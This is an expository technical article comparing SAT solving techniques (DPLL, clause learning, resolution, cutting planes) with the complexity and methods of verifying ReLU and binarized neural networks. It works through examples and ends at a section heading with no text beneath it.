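# SAT solving and neural network verification: their shared complexity and which SAT techniques transfer

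## The two problems and how they are solved

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Neural network verification is the problem of deciding whether any input from a given set makes a trained network break a stated rule. For example, the question may be whether some slight change to a photograph of a cat makes a classifier label it "dog". SAT was the first problem proved to be NP-complete, which means, roughly, that no known method solves every instance of it quickly. Engineers nonetheless routinely solve very large instances in chip design and software checking. Verification is a much younger field, and it is also NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a common kind of neuron. Given this shared complexity and the success with SAT, it is natural to hope that SAT techniques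 will also work for verification, but how well they do depends on the details of both problems.

### Satisfiability

SAT solvers usually take their input in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, v or ¬v. A clause joins literals with "or", written ∨, and a formula in CNF joins clauses with "and", written ∧. An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal in every clause true. For example, setting p and q to true satisfies (p ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬p ∨ q), whatever the value of r. A formula is satisfiable if it has at least one satisfying assignment, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

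The restriction to CNF is minor. Every Boolean formula has an equivalent in CNF, though multiplying a formula out can make it exponentially longer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains how the Tseitin transformation avoids this growth. It introduces a new variable for each subformula and adds clauses that tie the variable to the subformula's truth value, so the result is only linearly longer than the original.

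### Verifying a ReLU network

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z). It has two phases: an active neuron passes its input z on unchanged, and an inactive neuron outputs zero. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, writes a neuron with input z and output y as

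(z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ y = z).

Everything else in such a network is a linear equation. The network's only "or" is the choice of phase.

A verification problem then has three ingredients: constraints on the input, the equations of the network, and the negation of the property that ought to hold. In one of Albarghouthi's examples the input is a grayscale picture c of a cat, any pixel may change in brightness by up to 0.1, and the network returns a score r₁ for "cat" and r₂ for "dog". The property is that r₁ > r₂ for every picture in this range. The verifier therefore looks for a picture in the range with r₁ ≤ r₂. Any solution is a counterexample, a concrete picture that the network gets wrong. So "satisfiable" means here that a counterexample exists, and "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. (The words take some getting used to, since "unsatisfiable" is usually the answer one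 wants.)

A very small network shows what the search involves. Bollig describes one with two inputs and three ReLU neurons that computes the larger of its inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the property is that y never exceeds 1. Three neurons with two phases each give eight combinations. But x₂ is never negative, so we can treat the second neuron as always active and the third as always inactive. Only ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can be either active or inactive, because its input ranges from −1 to 1, so it is called unstable. If it is active, y = x₁, and a counterexample would need x₁ > 1, which the input constraints forbid. If it is inactive, y = x₂, and a counterexample would need x₂ > 1, which they also forbid. Neither case allows a counterexample, so the problem is unsatisfiable and the property holds for every allowed input.

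Each of those calculations is a linear program (LP), a set of linear equations and inequalities over real variables, often with a linear quantity to maximise. Here one can maximise y and compare the answer with 1. Fixing the phase of every neuron always leaves a linear program, however large the network, and known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. But n unstable neurons have 2ⁿ patterns of phases. ACAS Xu, a widely used benchmark, consists of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 5 inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, and 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. Not every neuron is unstable on every property, and many patterns are geometrically impossible, but a verifier still cannot try the rest one by one.

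The encoding treats weights and neuron values as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Albarghouthi cites Jia and Rinard, who found that a network proved robust over the reals may not be robust when its behaviour is analysed bit by bit. A complete verifier, one that always decides the property given enough time, therefore guarantees its answer only for the network with exact arithmetic.

### What "NP-complete" means

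Computer scientists classify problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Linear programming is in P. The class NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the evidence is hard. For SAT, the evidence is a satisfying assignment, which can be checked in one pass through the clauses. For verification, a list of phases is enough, because solving a single linear program either finds a counterexample with those phases or shows that none exists.

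A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them. Nobody has found one, and most researchers believe that none exists, but this is unproven. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. Searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is also NP-complete. Bollig proves this by building a network out of a formula's clauses. Without ReLUs, the same search reduces to a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

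A property holds exactly when it has no counterexample. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so Bollig classes deciding whether the property holds as coNP-complete. A counterexample is short, and anyone can check it by running the network. No one knows a form of evidence that is always short for showing that there are no counterexamples, and a proof may have to cover a great many cases.

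NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances of each size, so it does not determine how long any particular instance takes to solve. For example, every known complete algorithm for SAT needs exponential time on some formulas, yet solvers can handle practical instances with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses.

### DPLL and clause learning on one example

Most modern SAT solvers are based on an algorithm from the early 1960s called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It alternates between deduction and search. The deduction step, unit propagation, applies when all but one of a clause's literals are false. The remaining literal must then be true, so the solver sets it to true, which often triggers another such step. In Albarghouthi's example, (p) ∧ (¬p ∨ r) ∧ (¬r ∨ q), p must be true, which forces r and then q to be true, so the formula is solved without search.

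When propagation can assign no more values, the solver makes a decision by picking a variable and a value for it. Each decision opens a new level, numbered from 1, and values that follow by propagation belong to the current level. If every literal of some clause becomes false, the solver has reached a contradiction. It then undoes the latest decision and tries the other value. If both values have failed, it returns to the previous decision. When no alternatives remain, the formula is unsatisfiable.

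Now take four clauses from a larger formula:

(¬v1 ∨ v2), (¬v1 ∨ v3 ∨ v5), (¬v2 ∨ v4), (¬v3 ∨ ¬v4).

At level 3 the solver sets v5 to false. The second clause is now true only if ¬v1 or v3 is true, and since either could still be true, neither is forced. The decisions at levels 4 and 5 set variables that do not occur in these clauses. At level 6 the solver sets v1 to true, and propagation begins.

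| Assignment | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| v5 = false | 3 | decision |
| v1 = true | 6 | decision |
| v2 = true | 6 | (¬v1 ∨ v2), as v1 is true |
| v3 = true | 6 | (¬v1 ∨ v3 ∨ v5), as v1 is true and v5 false |
| v4 = true | 6 | (¬v2 ∨ v4), as v2 is true |

The clause (¬v3 ∨ ¬v4) is now false, since v3 and v4 are both true. Plain DPLL correctly sets v1 to false and continues the search below level 5, but it keeps no record of why v1 failed. If it later revises the decision at level 5, v1 becomes unassigned again, and setting it to true leads to the same contradiction by the same steps. This can happen four times with two irrelevant decisions in between, and about a million times with twenty.

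Clause learning prevents the repetition. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced it in 1996, and *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) describes it as an extension of DPLL that stores the causes of failed assignments in the form of new clauses. The solver finds the cause by resolution, a rule for combining two clauses: if one contains a variable and the other contains its negation, drop both and join what is left. Whatever satisfies the two old clauses satisfies the new one. The solver starts from the false clause and works backwards through the table, combining at each step with the reason for the most recent forced value:

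- (¬v3 ∨ ¬v4) with (¬v2 ∨ v4) gives (¬v2 ∨ ¬v3).
- (¬v2 ∨ ¬v3) with (¬v1 ∨ v3 ∨ v5) gives (¬v1 ∨ ¬v2 ∨ v5).
- (¬v1 ∨ ¬v2 ∨ v5) with (¬v1 ∨ v2) gives (¬v1 ∨ v5).

It stops as soon as the clause contains only one literal from the current level, which here is ¬v1. *On Enumerating Short Projected Models* (2021) uses the same rule. The learned clause, or conflict clause, is (¬v1 ∨ v5), and it excludes every assignment in which v1 is true and v5 is false. It omits the decisions at levels 4 and 5 because they did not contribute to the contradiction.

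The learned clause also determines where the search resumes. In backjumping, or non-chronological backtracking, the solver returns to the second highest level among the clause's literals, here from level 6 to level 3, and undoes all assignments above that level. At level 3, v5 is still false and v1 has no value, so the learned clause has one open literal. Propagation then sets v1 to false, and this deduction replaces the guess made at level 6.

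*A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) notes that adding the learned clause leaves the set of solutions unchanged, because the clause follows from the others, but can cut off branches early. In the example, if only v5 = false is given, propagation on the original four clauses forces nothing, whereas with the learned clause it immediately forces v1 = false. If v1 is set to true first, the learned clause brings no gain, because the original clauses already force v2, v4, ¬v3 and finally v5.

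DPLL with this addition is called conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. A learned clause's usefulness depends largely on its length, because a shorter clause excludes more assignments and forces a variable's value sooner. In a worked example in *Too much information* (2022), ten variables have values when the contradiction appears, and the solver learns a clause of only two literals. But a solver that learns from every conflict soon accumulates many clauses, which take up memory and slow propagation. CDCL solvers therefore also delete learned clauses that seem unhelpful.

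### Restarts, VSIDS and DPLL(T)

A restart takes the solver back to level 0. In the version of CDCL in *Clause Vivification by Unit Propagation in CDCL SAT Solvers* (2018), the solver checks a restart condition during the search and, when it holds, cancels every assignment that depends on a decision but keeps the learned clauses. Restarting helps because the solver made its earliest decisions when it had learned least, and a bad choice at level 1 can commit it to an enormous region without solutions. After a restart, it chooses again using everything it has learned since. Without the learned clauses, a solver with a fixed rule for decisions would repeat the same search.

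VSIDS, short for "variable state independent decaying sum", is a rule for choosing the next decision variable, introduced in 2001 by the solver Chaff. Each variable has a score that rises when the variable appears in a conflict, and all scores shrink steadily over time. The solver picks the unassigned variable with the highest score. This keeps the search on variables involved in recent conflicts, where another decision is likely to lead quickly to a contradiction and another useful clause. The scores take almost no computation to maintain, which matters because the solver makes decisions at a very high rate. They carry little information at the start of a search, when few conflicts have occurred.

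DPLL(T) extends the method to formulas whose parts are statements in another theory, such as linear inequalities over the real numbers. The SAT solver treats each inequality as a Boolean variable, and a separate theory solver checks whether the SAT solver's choices are compatible. Albarghouthi works through x ≥ 10 ∧ (x < 0 ∨ y ≥ 0), which becomes p ∧ (q ∨ r). The SAT solver first proposes p and q. The theory solver, in this case an algorithm for linear programs, rejects the pair because no number is both at least 10 and below 0. DPLL(T) therefore adds the clause (¬p ∨ ¬q) to the formula. The SAT solver next proposes p, ¬q and r, which the theory solver confirms with x = 10 and y = 0.

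For a ReLU network, the Boolean variables are the phases and the theory solver is a linear-programming routine. The efficiency of the search then depends heavily on the clauses the solver returns. In the simple scheme that Albarghouthi presents, the new clause negates the whole rejected assignment. For a network with 300 unstable neurons, that could mean a clause of 300 literals, which excludes only one of 2³⁰⁰ patterns and so barely narrows the search. If the theory solver can show that three of the phases are already incompatible with the rest of the problem, the clause has three literals and excludes an eighth of all patterns. In pure SAT, resolution finds short reasons with little computation, but in verification the reason for a contradiction lies in the arithmetic, and extracting it takes extra computation.

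### Integer programs and bounds

There is a second way to express the choice of phase, from operations research. A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For verification, a variable d that can only be 0 or 1 stands for a neuron's phase. In the network that computes a maximum, the unstable neuron has an input z between −1 and 1, and four inequalities describe its output r exactly:

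r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ d, r ≤ z + 1 − d.

When d = 1 they force r = z, and when d = 0 they force r = 0. Albarghouthi treats satisfiability over linear real arithmetic and mixed-integer programming (MIP) as equivalent, and grants that MIP solvers may sometimes be faster. He prefers the SAT-based framework because it can combine several theories, which would help to verify a network together with the program around it.

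MIP solvers get much of their power from relaxation. Allowing d to take any value between 0 and 1 leaves an ordinary linear program, which is easy to solve but allows outputs the network cannot produce. In the example, x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives z = 0, and with d = ½ the relaxed neuron may output ½ where the real one outputs 0. The relaxed maximum of y is therefore 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. A relaxed maximum of 1 or less would have proved the property without splitting into cases. Because it is higher, the solver has to split on the neuron's phase, and the bound falls to 1 in both halves. Branch and bound does this systematically, splitting into cases and discarding each case whose bound already settles it.

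Bound propagation takes even less computation. It computes a safe lower and upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, without solving a linear program. The crudest version uses only intervals. In the example, the first two neurons each output something between 0 and 1 and the third outputs 0, so y lies between 0 and 2. The upper limit of 2 is looser than 1.5 because the calculation ignores that the first two neurons both depend on x₂. More refined versions track such dependencies through linear expressions.

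The limits also identify neurons whose phase is fixed, which the search can then skip. Albarghouthi mentions that one can train a network so that most of its ReLUs are stable in this sense. Computing the limits consists mainly of matrix operations, so graphics processors can bound many cases at once, whereas a SAT solver follows one chain of implications at a time.

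## What the shared complexity proves and what it leaves open

The proof that finding a counterexample is NP-hard turns Boolean formulas into networks. It usually starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete version of SAT in which every clause has three literals. The network must have a counterexample exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

### A formula as a network

Bollig works with the formula

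(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄).

The network has one input per variable, x₁ to x₄, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A negated literal such as ¬X₁ has the value 1 − x₁. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the values of a clause's literals, a single ReLU is enough to compute whether the clause is true:

1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃).

When all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the result is 0. When at least one literal is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. The output y is the sum of the three results, so it counts the satisfied clauses. Setting X₁, X₂ and X₄ to true and X₃ to false gives y = 3. Setting all four to false makes the clause (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) false and gives y = 2.

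The property to verify is that y never reaches 3. A counterexample would be a satisfying assignment if every input were 0 or 1, but the inputs are real numbers. If all four are 0.5, every literal has the value 0.5, negated or not. The literals of each clause then add up to 1.5, all three ReLUs output 0, and y = 3. Setting every input to 0.5 gives a counterexample for any formula, even an unsatisfiable one. For example, three variables allow eight clauses, one for each pattern of negations, and every assignment makes exactly one of the eight false. Yet three inputs of 0.5 give y = 8. Constraints on the inputs cannot rule out 0.5, because they are linear inequalities, and linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between.

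So the network has to do it. For each input r, two more ReLUs compute

bool(r) = ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5.

Each gadget outputs the distance between r and 0.5, minus 0.5. This equals zero only when r is 0 or 1, and it is −0.5 at the midpoint. A counterexample must now give y = 3 and a zero from all four gadgets, so it is a satisfying assignment. The network has 11 ReLUs, three for the clauses and eight for the gadgets. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs m + 2n ReLUs, so the translation is fast.

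The phases of the gadget neurons encode the truth assignment. ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) is active if X₁ is true and inactive if X₁ is false. On this network, a verifier that searches over phases performs the same search as a SAT solver does over truth values.

### Two gaps in the original proof

In *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier of that name, Katz, Barrett and colleagues claimed that the verification problem is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange found errors in both halves of the proof but saw no reason to doubt the claim.

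One error concerned the gadget. Katz and colleagues chose a small number ε and required

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would pass. But take ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5. Both terms are 0, so the midpoint passes, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 does. The point with all inputs at 0.5 therefore survives, and the translation gives every formula a network with a counterexample, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The function bool(r) is Sälzer and Lange's replacement. Katz and colleagues fixed the gadget in a different way in a longer version of their paper.

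The other error concerned membership in NP, which requires short evidence for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as evidence, since one can run the network on it and check the output. That check is fast if the input is short to write down. However, a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they gave no argument that a polynomial number of digits is always enough. According to Sälzer and Lange, the longer version still has this gap.

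Their own proof instead uses the list of phases as evidence, with one bit for each ReLU. For a neuron with input z and output v, a bit of 1 adds the constraints z ≥ 0 and v = z, and a bit of 0 adds z ≤ 0 and v = 0. The linear program's size is proportional to the network's. Any solution is a counterexample, and any counterexample puts each neuron in some phase, so it solves the linear program for those phases.

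This also repairs the original argument. The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), uses the standard fact that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. A network that has a counterexample therefore has a short one, and running the network on it is valid evidence. It also follows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit k, because there are then at most 2ᵏ linear programs to solve, no matter how many inputs or linear neurons the network has.

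### How simple a hard network can be

The network built from the formula has several layers and five outputs, and one might hope that simpler networks are easier. Sälzer and Lange show that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough for NP-hardness. For the formula above, the output is

y = Σ (ReLU(0.5 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5)) − Σ ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃),

where the left sum runs over the four inputs and the right sum over the three clauses. The question is whether y can equal 2 when every input lies between 0 and 1. Each input adds at most 0.5, and adds that much only at 0 or 1, while a false clause subtracts 1. So y = 2 requires a satisfying assignment. The midpoint, which caused the trouble before, gives y = 0.

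*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for one hidden layer and one output on any input region that contains an open set, and for any threshold on the output. The hardness therefore does not depend on a particular box of inputs. It does not require particular weights either, since Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard if every weight and bias is zero, a fixed negative rational or a fixed positive rational, whatever those two rationals are. They argue that practical networks easily meet such conditions, and that a useful class of networks with fast exact verification is unlikely to exist. This is plausible, but a class is hard if it contains the networks built from formulas, even if nearly all its other networks are easy to verify.

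The hardness also survives random noise in the weights, so it does not depend on weights that fit together exactly, which a trained network is unlikely to have. Soltanalian (2026), in the technical report *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, studies this with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks a network, random noise shifts every weight and bias, and one averages the running time over the noise. (The same method explains why the simplex algorithm for linear programs is fast in practice despite its bad worst case.) Soltanalian proves that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed this way, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The result already holds for one hidden layer and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

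The proof starts from formulas with m clauses that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. A construction with four ReLUs per clause makes the network's maximum output exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. The maximum therefore differs between the two cases by at least m/30. The noise can also shift the output in proportion to m, but at this noise level the shift is too small to close the gap, except with probability at most e^(−m/8). If the best assignment to an unsatisfiable formula left only one clause false, the gap would stay at 1/3 however large m became, and the noise could exceed it.

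Soltanalian says that the theorem does not claim trained networks are usually hard to verify. The adversary still starts from a network built from a formula, and noise this small leaves the formula intact. The theorem does show that slightly irregular weights are not enough to make verification easy.

### Few inputs, many layers

All these constructions use at least one input per Boolean variable, so a hard formula needs many inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have only five, which ought to make them easier to verify, because a low-dimensional input space allows fewer patterns of phases.

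In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, each neuron changes phase along a hyperplane, and the n hyperplanes divide the input space into a number of regions that grows only like nᵈ. All phases are fixed within a region, so a verifier can solve one linear program per region. With 300 neurons and five inputs, there are at most about 20 billion regions, compared with 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of phases. With h hidden layers of n neurons each, the bound grows to n^(hd). ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the bound is 50³⁰, a number with 51 digits.

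A better algorithm would remove d from the exponent. Its running time could depend on d in any way, as long as this factor only multiplied a fixed polynomial in the network's size. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in d. It proves that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever produces a positive output is W[1]-hard in d. W[1] is the lowest level of a hierarchy of problems that are presumably not fixed-parameter tractable, and each further hidden layer raises the hardness by one level.

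Their proof starts from the problem of picking one vertex of each colour in a graph with k colours so that every two chosen vertices are joined by an edge. The difficult part is keeping the number of inputs proportional to k, a restriction that ordinary NP-hardness proofs don't have. The proof also gives a lower bound on running time under the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. For networks of any fixed depth, the exponent must grow in proportion to d, so going through all the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. Froese and colleagues show that if the depth can grow, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

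None of this means that an ACAS Xu property takes anything like 50³⁰ steps. Katz and colleagues proved several of them in 2017.

### Why fast SAT solvers do not give fast verifiers

Translating SAT into verification shows that a verifier can solve SAT. Using SAT solvers for verification requires the reverse translation, from verification into SAT. The NP-completeness of SAT guarantees that this translation exists and produces a formula of polynomial size, but not that a solver will solve the formula quickly. Solvers that can solve huge industrial formulas fail on some much smaller ones, including certain random formulas. A formula that describes a network's arithmetic could be easy or hard for them.

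There are reasons to be pessimistic. To write a weighted sum in clauses, one has to represent the numbers in binary and describe every multiplication and addition as a circuit. One linear equation becomes a large set of clauses about bits and carries. A linear-programming solver can add two inequalities in a single step, but a SAT solver has to rediscover the result bit by bit, and unit propagation deduces little until most of the bits have values. (Quantized networks, which compute with few bits in the first place, can be even harder to verify.)

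One can instead leave the arithmetic outside the SAT solver, as DPLL(T) does, and encode only whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Katz and colleagues report that, in the worst case, the naive version of this method splits a network of n ReLUs into 2ⁿ subproblems. They and others observed this behaviour in practice, so the method works only for very small networks. The solver splits this much because the Boolean part of the problem contains one choice per neuron and no clause that connects two neurons. Every pattern of active and inactive neurons therefore satisfies it, and only the linear equations can rule a pattern out.

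The networks are also very different. In the 11-neuron network, a clause neuron depends on only three inputs, the weights are simple, and every gadget neuron is unstable by design. The ACAS Xu networks have fully connected layers and trained weights. Katz and colleagues expected poor worst-case performance but found it reasonable in practice, "as is often the case with SAT and SMT solvers". Their explanation is specific to networks. The solver could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which shrank the search space by an order of magnitude or more. This is a good reason for hope about verification, but it has little to do with the reduction from SAT.

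### Search trees as proofs

Proof complexity offers a better argument for borrowing SAT techniques. It studies how long a proof must be using only certain rules. When a solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, the record of its search amounts to a proof. If every proof of that formula under the solver's rules is exponentially long, the solver takes exponential time, no matter how it chooses variables to branch on.

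The clauses (p ∨ q), (p ∨ ¬q), (¬p ∨ q) and (¬p ∨ ¬q) cannot all be satisfied at once. DPLL sets p to false and finds that neither value of q works. Resolution, the rule that also produces learned clauses, combines (p ∨ q) and (p ∨ ¬q) into (p). DPLL then sets p to true and fails again, and resolution combines the other two clauses into (¬p). Resolving (p) with (¬p) gives the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The same method turns any failed DPLL search into a resolution proof with the same tree shape as the search.

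A tree-like proof can use each derived clause only once, whereas general resolution can reuse clauses freely, as a solver with clause learning does. Some families of formulas have short proofs in general resolution, but their shortest tree-like proofs are exponentially long. DPLL without learning is bound to be slow on these formulas. With learning and restarts, a solver can reach a short proof if it makes the right decisions, but the theory does not specify which decisions those are.

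Some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof even in general resolution. The standard example is the pigeonhole formula, which encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes and no two share a hole. The formula is obviously unsatisfiable, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of its unsatisfiability has exponential length. Clause learning cannot avoid this, because it derives every learned clause by resolution.

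Cutting planes can. This proof system works with linear inequalities over whole numbers. One may add inequalities, multiply or divide them by positive numbers, and round. Suppose there are three pigeons and two holes, and let a, b and c be 1 if the respective pigeon sits in the left hole and 0 otherwise. Since no two may share it,

a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1.

Adding these gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3, so a + b + c ≤ 1.5. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 1. The same is true for the right hole. The two holes therefore hold at most two pigeons, but there are three. Similar steps work for every n, and the proof's length grows only polynomially in n. Cutting planes can also simulate any resolution proof without much extra length, so the system is strictly stronger than resolution.

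Rounding is essential here because, without it, putting half of each pigeon in each hole would satisfy every inequality. This is the same loophole as setting every network input to 0.5.

### Leaves that close by linear programming

DPLL closes a branch when some clause is false, whereas a verifier closes one with arithmetic. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a branch-and-bound search in which the verifier looks for the minimum of a function f, and the property is proved once f has a positive lower bound on every leaf of the search tree. If the verifier uses linear programs, it can certify such a leaf with a list of multipliers, one for each inequality. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1. A single certificate can combine inequalities from every layer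 of the network.

On networks built from formulas, this extra power helps very little. Suppose we relax the problem for the 11-neuron network so that each phase variable may take any value between 0 and 1. When x₁ = 0.5, both neurons of its gadget have input 0, but with a phase variable of ½ each may output up to 0.25. Their outputs can then sum to 0.5, which makes bool(x₁) = 0, so the relaxation allows the midpoint again. When the verifier fixes some phases, it also fixes the values of some variables, but the rest can stay at 0.5. A clause with two such variables still sums to at least 1, so it satisfies the linear program's constraint. The program forces an open literal to 1 only when all the other literals in its clause are false, which is just unit propagation.

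A verifier that splits on phases and solves only this relaxation is thus no better than DPLL on these networks. The lower bounds for tree-like resolution, including the one for pigeonhole formulas, also apply to it. Solving extra linear programs to tighten the bounds of individual neurons can make it somewhat stronger. Clause learning would help the verifier just as it helps DPLL. For example, if the phases make X₁, X₂ and X₃ false, y cannot exceed 2, and the conflict involves only three phases.

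For trained networks, the comparison with resolution fails in both directions. A verifier may close a leaf while many neurons are still unstable, because the linear program combines constraints from the whole network. The search tree can therefore be small even where a resolution proof would be very long. Similarly, if the pigeonhole problem is formulated from the start with the constraint that the variables for each hole add up to at most 1, one linear program refutes it without branching, and Haken's lower bound for resolution does not limit the search.

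Learned clauses may help much less in verification than in SAT. A verifier's conflict clause has to include the phases used in the certificate, and in a densely connected network these could be most of the phases fixed on the branch. Clauses that long would barely improve on plain tree search. Cutting planes have an advantage here because they tighten the relaxation, which improves the lower bounds used to close leaves.

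Proof-complexity theorems about ReLU verification are hard to find. Papers on verifiers mostly compare running times, and there may not yet be a result like the separation between tree-like and general resolution for the proofs that verifiers produce. A theorem about trained networks would also need a mathematical description of what training produces. SAT researchers never needed such a description of industrial formulas because they simply tried solvers on them. For now, experiments will have to determine whether conflict clauses over phases are short enough to be worth storing.

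## Binarized networks as pure SAT problems

Ordinary networks are hard for SAT solvers because weighted sums of real numbers become huge when encoded as Boolean circuits. In a binarized network, every weight and every activation (the value a neuron passes on) is +1 or −1. Each neuron uses the sign function instead of ReLU, so it outputs +1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. These networks suit phones and embedded devices because they need little memory and run on simple bitwise operations. If +1 stands for true and −1 for false, the network is a Boolean function, and a SAT solver can search it for counterexamples without a theory solver.

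### One neuron in six clauses

Take a neuron with weights (1, 1, −1) and threshold 0. Its output y is +1 exactly when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 0. Each of the three terms is +1 or −1, so the sum is −3, −1, 1 or 3, and it is non-negative exactly when at least two terms are +1. In Boolean terms, y is true when at least two of the literals x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃ are true. If y is true, no two of these literals can both be false:

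(¬y ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂), (¬y ∨ x₁ ∨ ¬x₃), (¬y ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

If y is false, no two of them can both be true:

(y ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), (y ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ x₃), (y ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃).

In every binarized neuron, a negative weight negates its input, and the neuron outputs +1 when at least k of its n literals are true. This condition is a cardinality constraint. An ordinary clause is the case k = 1, so a neuron can also encode a clause, provided that weights may be 0 as well as ±1. Verification is therefore still NP-complete, and the reduction from SAT no longer needs a gadget to exclude inputs of 0.5.

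Trained binarized networks do contain some real numbers, usually from batch normalization, which shifts and rescales the sum by learned constants before the sign function. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) shows that these constants only move the threshold. In one example, a neuron outputs +1 when x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27. The left side is always a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to −1 doesn't change the neuron's output. Since x₁ − x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, the neuron outputs −1 only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, so it computes x₁ ∨ ¬x₂.

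### Larger neurons

Listing all the clauses works only for small neurons. A neuron with n literals and a threshold of k needs "n + 1 choose k" clauses. That is 6 for the neuron above, but about 2 × 10²⁹ for a neuron with 100 inputs and k = 50.

Narodytska and colleagues avoid this growth with a sequential counter. It introduces a variable r(i, j) that is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens if j of the first i − 1 literals were already true, or if j − 1 of them were and the i-th literal is true too:

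r(i, j) ⇔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1)).

Each such equivalence takes four clauses. The neuron with 100 inputs now needs about 5,000 extra variables and 20,000 clauses, and its output is r(100, 50). *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) instead uses cardinality networks, which sort the literals with a circuit and grow more slowly when k is large.

In the output layer, "class 3 beats class 7" is also a cardinality constraint, because subtracting class 7's score from class 3's cancels the terms with equal weights and doubles the others.

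### An off-the-shelf solver on handwritten digits

Narodytska and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and on two harder variants, one with rotated digits and one with photographic backgrounds. Their network had a first layer of 200 neurons, three layers of 100 and an output layer, and it classified 95.7% of the plain digits correctly. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. For 200 images from each dataset, the solver had five minutes per image to find a small change that altered the label or prove that there was none.

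With changes of at most one gray level per pixel, the SAT solver Glucose settled 180 of the 200 plain digits. SCIP, an integer-programming solver, settled 130 on the same network and images, and the gaps were similar on the other two datasets. SCIP probably settled fewer because its linear program rules out little before most variables are fixed. The relaxation again allows the midpoint, so a layer whose inputs are all ½ can also have outputs of ½, whatever its thresholds.

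Glucose also slowed down when pixels were allowed to change more. On the digits with photographic backgrounds, it settled 191 images when pixels could change by one gray level and 104 when they could change by five. The number it proved robust fell from 138 to 3, so 101 of the 104 answers at the larger setting were counterexamples.

The team also tried a search that splits the network after its first layer. One solver call proposes a change to the image together with the first layer's outputs, and a second call checks whether those outputs can lead to a wrong label. If they cannot, the second call identifies a subset of the outputs that is enough to rule out a wrong label, and the search excludes every proposal containing that subset. This is much like learning a clause over the first layer's outputs. The search settled 197 of the rotated digits, against 179 for the plain SAT method, but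 only 171 of the plain digits, against 180.

### Counting inside the solver

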